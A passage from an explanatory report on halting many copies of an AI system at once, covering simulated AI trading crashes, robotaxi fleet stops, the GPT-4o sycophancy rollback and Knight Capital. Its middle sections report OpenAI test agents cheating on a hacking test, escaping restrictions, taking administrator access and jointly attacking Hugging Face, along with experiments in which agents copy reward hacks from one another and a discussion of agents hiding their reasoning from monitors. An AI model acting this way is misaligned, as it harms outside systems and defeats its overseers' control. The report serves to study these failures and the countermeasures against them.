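A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.1 typically produce a combined order of 318, as calculated earlier. Dividing 1,000² by 318² gives 9.9, so the supervisor can find the effective number without seeing any individual client's order.

But correlation was a poor warning of market-wide losses. Kohli's "fragility index" worked better. In a simplified form that did just as well in the tests, it is

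Fragility index = price impact × market volatility × √(typical size of the agents' combined order)

Price impact is how much a given order moves prices in that market. Kohli created 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to forecast tail losses in the second half. In the 80 markets held out for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in losses, while provider concentration explained none. The index did well partly because it uses the same square-root rule that sets prices in the simulation. Nobody has tested it on real trading by AI agents.

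### Which assumptions matter most

Kohli used real data for stock returns from 1990 to 2022, providers' market shares and the similarity of AI models' decisions. AI advisers do not yet trade at scale, so there was no comparable data on their trading. Kohli instead used scenarios for the share of the market they manage and the proportion of agents with each risk rule.

The volatility targets make agents sell together almost by design. A client with 30 per cent of their savings in shares has an annual volatility target of 6 per cent, and a client with 90 per cent has a target of 18 per cent. Both portfolios exceed their targets when share volatility passes 20 per cent, just above the index's long-run average of 19 per cent, so cautious and adventurous clients start selling at nearly the same time. Unsurprisingly, varying the settings helps a lot, though real investors can share a rule this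 closely, as leveraged funds do.

Models may also be harder to separate from automatic rules in practice. If platforms let language models choose the risk settings, copies of one model might choose similar settings, and the shared model would then cause the shared selling that Kohli attributes to automation.

The main result held across 14 changes to the simulation's assumptions, with the combination cutting tail losses by 59 to 70 per cent. In another test, Kohli made liquidity shrink even more during market stress. One of three markets then collapsed without the measures, while all three remained stable with them.

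Wang and Saxena's simulation, which used decisions from real language models, gives more limited support. Slower selling and varied investor profiles each raised the number of agents needed for a crash but did not remove the danger. After a false report, splitting each sale into four orders over four minutes prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. With five different investor profiles among the agents, the market crashed in only 4 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents but in every run with 400.

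### What happens during a halt in earlier simulations

Kohli represents all other investors by a price formula, so a pause cannot attract bargain hunters. *The deeds of speed*, a Bank of England staff study by Kårvik, Noss and colleagues (2018), includes such buyers. Crashes occurred in its model when fast traders could act much more often than a slower trader who bought whenever the price fell below fair value. A five-minute halt made crashes smaller and less frequent because it gave the slower trader time to respond. But part of the benefit came from a second rule, meant to imitate an auction, that let all traders act equally often for five minutes after the halt.

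In *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, the selling fades with time. Mistaken sell orders end on a fixed schedule, and traders selling to limit their losses gradually realise that the share's value has not changed. Both processes continue during the halt, so less selling remains when trading resumes. A fault in a shared AI model would not usually disappear by itself.

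In a simulated market, Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2016), in *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*, found that a five-minute halt after a 5 per cent price move made crashes last 13.3 minutes on average instead of 7.1. Most of the extra time was the halt itself. Fast traders helped cause the crashes, but they also restored liquidity afterwards, and the halt kept them out. A rule that stopped trading before the price could move that far eliminated crashes by definition, because the study counted only falls of at least 5 per cent. If AI agents came to supply much of the buying after a crash, a breaker that limited their purchases as well as their sales could also delay the recovery.

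## Misbehaviour spreading among AI agents, and how it was stopped

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills. Nearly all the attackers ran on the same model. OpenAI had paused some of its tests a few days before the attack and paused much more afterwards, so the incident offers rare evidence of how halts affect real agents.

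The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They had only six days at OpenAI, so most of the reading was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI also chose the dates they could investigate. Their main sequence of events agrees with OpenAI's account, but their finer estimates are less certain.

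### How a cheat became an attack

Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness, and some of these tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and got past their restrictions by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI had given them for other purposes.

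The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), a member of the investigation. But they wrongly thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days trying to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the program worked.

Many agents had read the same published description of the test, which did include such a check, and they repeated the mistake to one another. Correct information about the scoring might have removed the main reason for the attack, but the agents would also have learned from it that they could cheat.

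| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 11 pm | An agent sets up the main message board |
| Three hours after the first message | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 11 July, 4:40 am | An agent finds a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, from about 6 am | The share of agents in the attack climbs quickly |
| 12 July, 1:30 am | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators |
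| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test and disables the message board |

About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two attackers picked at random would therefore have about a 90 per cent chance of sharing a model (0.95² + 0.05²).

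The shared model was probably one cause of the misbehaviour. OpenAI had trained it while agents could already reach an earlier, unintended message board, and the training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their instructions. But agents also influenced one another. Of 533 agents using the new board before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real outside system, then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, so sharing a model did not make every agent act alike.

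### The first pause erased the messages but kept the model

OpenAI had already broken up the agents' communications once. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to test agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents used the shared software so heavily that it crashed, and investigators then found that agents had given themselves administrator access.

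Over the next two days OpenAI paused some tests, removed shared passwords and blocked the weakness it had found. It also replaced the software with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. The people leading the response did not know how important the message board was, so they were trying to fix a security hole rather than keep the agents apart.

Tests resumed on 7 July. The earliest agents in METR's records started at about 9 pm that day, and by 5 pm on 8 July some were using a message board again, by a new route. Six hours later another agent, unaware of that board, set up what became the main one. The pause had removed the old messages and one way of sending them, but the agents still ran on a model that tended to look for such channels, and they still had tasks they could not solve.

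### What stopped the attack

METR does not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. It suspects some outside process shut them down, since they had not discussed running out of time. The agents that stopped included all eleven main coordinators METR identified. Activity then dropped sharply, though the agents had also learned little about the scoring program and may have been losing interest. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

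The attack on Hugging Face therefore lasted about three days and ended before OpenAI noticed it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July while investigating an alert from the day before. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses, in which AI systems read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

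Meanwhile, agents had continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared software and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this, because the material would still have been there.

This time OpenAI acted on both. It blocked the test, disabled the parts of the software that carried the messages, and by 23 July had reported shutting down the family of models behind the attack. Six days later it found one more version still running.

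### Two longer pauses

OpenAI announced the first longer pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped research models from running code or using tools with internet access until it had reviewed each kind of work. OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, after a smaller incident on 20 September. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

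| | Pause announced 18 August | Pause announced 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite internet restrictions |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models |
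| What changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training | Two new barriers, then offline training and heavier security testing |
| Condition for restarting | Each kind of work had to meet the new security rules | OpenAI had to be confident in its additional safeguards |

Neither pause had a preset length, unlike a 15-minute trading halt. After the first, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the models were behaving well. Its condition for ending the second pause was vaguer. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and it would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

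The August changes also reversed what happens when staff are in doubt. On 27 June, staff had let the test continue. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

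The trigger also depends on agents writing down what they are really doing. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In July the agents were often explicit about cheating, which would have helped, but more secretive agents might delay the trigger.

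Detection was much faster in September. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers 3 minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI decided not to resume the training run that had produced the incident, although that run already penalised this kind of escape. It planned to start a new run with more measures to keep the model within its task. This pause could therefore change the model as well as its surroundings, which the pause in early July had not done.

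Better isolation may still leave gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after the restart, lists communication across isolated tasks among the problems its test agents had found. It is encouraging that OpenAI looked for such gaps and found some, but it would be risky to assume that agents can never restore communication.

### Is 35 seconds fast enough?

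OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop any of its research jobs in which a model is producing output. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the central system fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in the September incident, which may be one reason for this precaution.

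The new system is a kill switch when a person orders the halt and a circuit breaker when the halt is automatic. OpenAI automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The system covers research jobs, not the products that customers use. Stopping a job does not fix the fault, so someone still has to find it and decide whether to restart. In August OpenAI was drawing up clearer rules on who could approve a restart.

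Agents on the July message board posted about 70,000 messages and files in 121 hours, or nearly ten a minute. This gives a rough idea of how much agents can do in 35 seconds.

| Delay before output stops | Messages and files posted at the average July rate |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds after an order | 6 |
| 18 minutes, as long as the September alert took to reach reviewers | About 170 |
| One hour, the limit for an alert and a decision under the August rules | About 580 |

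On 11 July the agents were posting faster than this, but the attack still took hours to draw in most of them. A halt one hour after the first successful data theft would have come at 5:40 am, before the rush to join. Thirty-five seconds is therefore quick enough to limit this kind of spread, and OpenAI's main problem in July was that it took eight days to notice. Even so, six messages can do lasting damage. On 10 July one agent found 14 working logins for Hugging Face and shared them with the others. Stopping every agent a few seconds later would have left the logins on the board for the next agents to use.

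### Testing whether cheating spreads

The July incident had no control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated them more carefully in 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, a total that counts each agent once for every round it played. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

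The agents wrote programs to solve problems that each came with one faulty test. Suppose a program has to add two numbers, but one test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, but an agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An honest agent could submit the correct program or report the faulty test.

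When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them read the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted anything that passed the tests, including cheats. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

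Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the problems. If a problem was hard to cheat on, nobody in the team would have cheated earlier or been likely to cheat later. In a fairer comparison, Vaid chose how many accepted cheats to put in the record, and one cheat raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent. That is still a large effect, but the starting rate is much higher.

The starting rate of cheating was high because one sentence in the instructions said that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that had not seen anyone else's work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when it was left out. The sentence was a shared cause of cheating across agents, and the teammate's example then spread it further.

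### Why rejecting a cheat was not enough

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated anyway.

Labels made some difference, but agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every correct program fails. Vaid suggests that removing the cheat from the record might work better, although the experiments did not test this. Likewise, a correction published during a halt may be less effective than hoped if agents can still read the original mistake.

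Warnings worked best when they came early. After one honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had not been labelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent if it had already been marked there as accepted.

Agents were also more likely to cheat if they remembered an earlier cheat being accepted. Some agents solved a second problem without seeing teammates' work. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on it, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Starting a new conversation removed most of the difference, even though the model stayed the same.

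### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. None of the work was labelled. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Copying was not the only reason agents cheated. In the networks without warnings, 11 per cent of agents cheated on the first problem in the first round after the planted cheat. But the planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the 191 agents that were free to choose, so most of the early cheats came from agents that had not seen another agent cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted these agents to cheat. In a separate test, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest programs fail, while none did when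 they saw no other work.

Cheating on that problem rose to 30 per cent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating also depended heavily on the task.

### Did sharing a model matter?

Vaid's first 14 experiments, including those on networks, used GPT-5.6 Luna. They show that cheating can spread among copies of one model, but not whether it spreads faster among copies than among different models. Vaid tested other models separately, by showing them a record in which a cheat had been accepted.

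| Model | Cheated without seeing an accepted cheat | Cheated after seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 per cent | 96 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 per cent | 86 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (separate experiment) | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

Several different models were willing to copy cheats, so using more than one model helps only if at least some of them resist. Claude reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude's resistance may not carry over to other versions or tasks.

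### Cutting links or stopping the model

A simple formula shows how links and models each affect the spread:

New cheats per cheat = agents that see it × share that might copy × chance that each of those copies

Cheating grows when the value is above 1, because each cheat leads to more than one other, and dies out when the value is below 1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Change | Calculation | New cheats per cheat |
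|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 1 × 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Each agent's work reaches only two others | 2 × 1 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 per cent of agents use a model that never copies | 5 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Early warnings make copying less likely | 5 × 1 × 0.15 | 0.75 |

Cutting links can therefore stop contagion without stopping every agent, even if the agents use different models. This would have helped in July, when agents on both models used the same board. But cutting links doesn't prevent cheating that begins without copying, which the formula leaves out. And if the model tends to look for new links, as OpenAI's did, the cut may last less than a day.

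Stopping the model removes that tendency only until the model restarts, unless someone retrains it or changes the task that provokes the tendency. Anything the agents left behind can still influence others. Before restarting, an operator would need to clear the shared records, reset the agents' memories and correct whatever triggered the misbehaviour. In Vaid's experiment with fresh agents, clearing the record and the conversation removed most of the effect of seeing a cheat, but about a third of the agents still cheated on the new problem.

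## Stopping every copy at once: a robotaxi fleet and a chatbot update

Shutting down OpenAI's test agents delayed some research but stranded nobody, whereas stopping a car can do more harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, where they held up buses, fire engines and an ambulance. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had discovered that an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company restored the previous version and kept the chatbot running throughout.

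### Why the cars stopped

A fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution early on, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

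In a filing to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first lights go dark, and cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park or recall its cars |
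| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. This figure is for stops rather than cars, and some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic, although the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, describes them as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, a little over 60, people had to retrieve the car. The fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights.

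Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because each car did what Waymo had programmed it to do. Like the trading firms that withdrew in May 2010, each car had a sensible rule for stopping when in doubt, and the trouble was that so many cars followed it at once.

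### How the queue grew

Waymo said in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times.

Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each has a 2 per cent chance of needing an answer from a remote operator in any minute. That makes 16 requests a minute on average. If the operators can answer 30 a minute, unrelated requests will exceed 30 in fewer than one minute in a thousand. A power cut raises the chance for every car at once, and a queue forms.

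The queue does eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars still moving send requests only as fast as the operators answer them. With N cars, a chance p that a moving car needs help in a given minute, and c answers a minute, this happens when

Cars standing still = N − c/p

The table applies this to the invented fleet of 800 cars.

| Chance that a moving car needs help each minute | Cars standing still | Time each one waits |
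|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Almost none | Almost none |
| 4 per cent | 50 | 1.7 minutes |
| 5 per cent | 200 | 6.7 minutes |
| 10 per cent | 500 | 16.7 minutes |

Once requests exceed what the operators can handle, a small increase leaves many more cars stopped in the road. Going from 4 to 5 per cent quadruples the number.

A real queue can be worse than this. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering one car's request might not free it if the car in front was still waiting. Clearing the jam means releasing cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Smith also suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many, though he was speculating about what happened at Waymo.

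The formula also suggests that Waymo might not have needed to stop the whole fleet. At 5 per cent, the operators could keep up with 600 cars, so taking a quarter of the fleet off the road early would have prevented the queue. But a car can't leave the road instantly, and driving back to a depot may mean crossing more dark traffic lights and sending the operators more requests. To avoid adding to the congestion, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which probably kept the queue shorter too.

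### What the stop cost the city

At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

City staff also struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for such calls. The company told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed answers on the hotline, so the same overload had stopped the cars and blocked the main way to get them moved. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has required operators to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

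### Fixes and further stops

In December, Waymo took nearly an hour after the surge in requests to decide to suspend the service. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. The alert resembles the trigger of a circuit breaker, but staff still decide what to do.

Waymo also built a way to tell its cars that a region has a power cut, which reduces the number of requests they send. In the invented fleet, lowering the chance of a request from 5 to 2.5 per cent would remove the queue without extra operators. But because every car gets the same update, a mistake in it could make the whole fleet drive too boldly at junctions.

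Marking power cuts also addressed only one problem. It would have done little on 4 July 2026, when crowds and traffic around a fireworks display immobilised dozens of Waymo cars and trapped shuttle buses behind them, as KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports. The president of the firefighters' union described how a line of Waymo cars can fail when "the first one doesn't know what to do". This is contagion, since the cars behind may be working perfectly but have nowhere to go.

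Stopping went more smoothly when Waymo could plan for it. At 4 am on 23 November 2026, it paused its Bay Area service before a forecast storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing before a storm lets cars stay in the depot, where they can't block ambulances. Five days earlier, Waymo had suspended the service only after flooding had begun. The forecast gave it time to act sooner, but few faults in AI systems come with advance warning.

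Waymo has also tried halting only part of its service. In May 2026 it took its cars off freeways, but not other roads, after several drove into sections closed for construction. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* describes their gradual return, starting in Phoenix. In November, California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction zone. The work done during Waymo's own pause may have been incomplete, although some of those incidents may have happened before that pause.

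### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped more suddenly on 31 March 2026. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped.

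One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that the app kept showing the trip as active and customer service did not answer. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic around him. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

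Police blamed a "system failure" without identifying what had failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems. Analysts quoted by TechNode suggested that the cars had activated a "safe stop", and that its designers may not have planned for so many cars using it at once.

If Zhu is right, neither a central kill switch nor an emergency update would have helped, because neither could have reached the cars. Zhu said that cars in this position should be able to pull over to the roadside, which they would have to do without outside help. In San Francisco, by contrast, operators could still answer, but not quickly enough. Pulling over while waiting would have helped in both cities, provided there was space at the roadside.

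Baidu suspended the service across Wuhan and brought it back gradually. A gradual return limits the damage if the fault is still there, because only some of the cars will stop again. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that the authorities also ordered a review and barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets. The ban kept fleets from growing during the review but did not by itself repair the cars already in use.

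### Safe and harmful places to stop

Engineers call the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what qualifies, because otherwise a company could count stopping in a busy lane. He also thinks a car that stops there to wait for help might not deserve the label "level 4", which means it can handle its usual conditions without a human taking over.

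A trading agent can usually stop safely. If it stops sending orders, its client keeps whatever they already owned. But stopping can harm an investor who needs to sell to repay a loan, or a bank that has to keep trading to limit its risk on options. A kill switch that also blocked payments could hurt people who had nothing to do with the trading.

The number of copies that stop also matters. Other drivers can go around one robotaxi waiting in a lane, but a hundred can block the roads that tow trucks need to reach them. Likewise, one trading firm that stops buying shares does little harm, but in May 2010 many stopped at once. An idle state that is safe for one copy may be harmful when every copy enters it together, and a test on a single car or agent won't reveal this.

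California's new rules let emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A simple order to halt would leave the cars in firefighters' way. The rule will work only if the cars can still drive out of the zone, and cars in San Francisco and Wuhan had difficulty driving away.

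### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025, ChatGPT had one default personality for its roughly 500 million weekly users. An update to its GPT-4o model made it flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and how the company responded.

| Date in April 2025 | Event |
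|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and change its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts bringing back the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users all have the previous version, while some paying users are still waiting |

The update combined several changes to the model's training, including a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

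The checks before release shared this weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, how often people choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and flattery can improve that score. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI trusted the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

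A circuit breaker that measured user ratings would probably have failed for the same reason, since a more flattering model might have kept its ratings high. In Wang and Saxena's simulated exchange pause, too, the fault changed the measurement that was supposed to reveal it. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when other results look good.

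### Why a rollback is different from a halt

On Sunday night, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm but left the model itself unchanged. OpenAI then replaced the updated model with the earlier one, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. During that time, some people were talking to the updated model and others to the earlier one.

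People could keep using ChatGPT during the rollback, including the many whose questions were unlikely to prompt flattery. A halt would have taken the service away from everyone, but it would have ended the flattery at once, whereas the rollback finished more than a day after staff had recognised the problem. Neither a halt nor a rollback could undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

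Sharing a model made the repair easier because OpenAI could remove the fault everywhere by reversing the one update that had introduced it. The flattery also did not spread between users' conversations, so there was no shared message board to clear, unlike after the Hugging Face attack.

The rollback worked because the fault was new and OpenAI still had a version without it. An earlier version would have been little help if the fault had come from training data that both versions shared. Rolling back may also restore problems that the update had fixed.

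For trading agents, 24 hours would be far too slow, because a market can crash within minutes. A provider could stop the agents first and switch them to another version during the halt. A 15-minute halt would be long enough only if the replacement was ready and the provider had practised the switch.

### A fallback that fails differently

A fallback is whatever takes over when the main system fails, such as an earlier model, a simpler program or a person. Its value depends on how it performs at exactly those times:

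Chance that both fail = chance that the system fails × chance that the fallback fails when the system has failed

Suppose the main system fails on one day in a hundred. If the fallback also fails on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on one day in 10,000. But if the conditions that cause the main system to fail also cause the fallback to fail half the time, both will fail on one day in 200, which is 50 times as often.

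Waymo's remote operators were a good fallback when a single car needed help, usually answering promptly, but a poor one when the whole fleet needed help at once, because every car relied on the same small group of people. The previous version of GPT-4o was a fallback that could serve every user at once, as it had a few days earlier.

A company can test a fallback before it needs one, but it would have to give the fallback the same inputs that cause the main system to fail, and test all the copies at the same time. A trial with one Waymo car at one dark traffic light would probably have shown no problem.

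## Kill switches for AI trading: the rules in force and the Bank of England's proposal

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital traded shares for about 45 minutes while staff searched for the problem. The firm lost more than $460 million. Rules in the United States and the European Union require trading firms to have controls against such faults, but each firm's controls act only on its own orders. The Bank of England is asking whether markets also need a way to stop many firms' AI agents at once when the model they share goes wrong.

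### How Knight lost $460 million

The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

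In late July 2012 a technician copied new software to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the seven updated servers would buy 100 and stop, but the eighth would keep sending orders because it received no signal that the customer already had the shares.

The eighth server turned 212 small customer orders into trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It would also have to buy back about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold in 74 others.

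Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails naming the old function, but staff did not normally read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted within about a second.

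Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old function running on those servers too. OpenAI's rollback of ChatGPT worked because the earlier version did not have the fault, but Knight's fault came from the earlier version.

The exchanges' safeguards offered limited protection. Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading in 75 shares whose prices moved by over 5 per cent. Thirty-eight of those shares moved by no more than 10 per cent, too little to trigger the single-stock pauses then in force.

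### What each firm must have

The United States already had a rule against this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 and later found that Knight had broken it. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block erroneous orders and any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. For example, if a broker has a limit of $100 million and has already committed $95 million, its systems should reject a new $10 million order before it reaches the exchange. The broker's chief executive must certify that the controls meet the rule.

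The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, also require pre-trade limits. A firm must have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue where it trades. It must also limit how often a trading strategy can repeat. Once the strategy reaches that limit, the system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

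| Control | What it stops | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit (US and EU) | Orders that would take the firm past a preset amount | No new orders once Knight reached the limit |
| Repeat limit (EU) | A strategy that has acted too many times | The router shuts down after a set number of repeats |
| Kill functionality (EU) | All of the firm's waiting orders | Waiting orders disappear, but Knight keeps the shares it has bought |

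Cancelling orders alone would have done little for Knight, because most of the damage came from trades that had already gone through. The limits would have helped more, since they take effect without anyone having to understand the fault.

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The listed uses include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not trading, so the rule will not apply to most trading agents.

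### Forty firms, forty decisions

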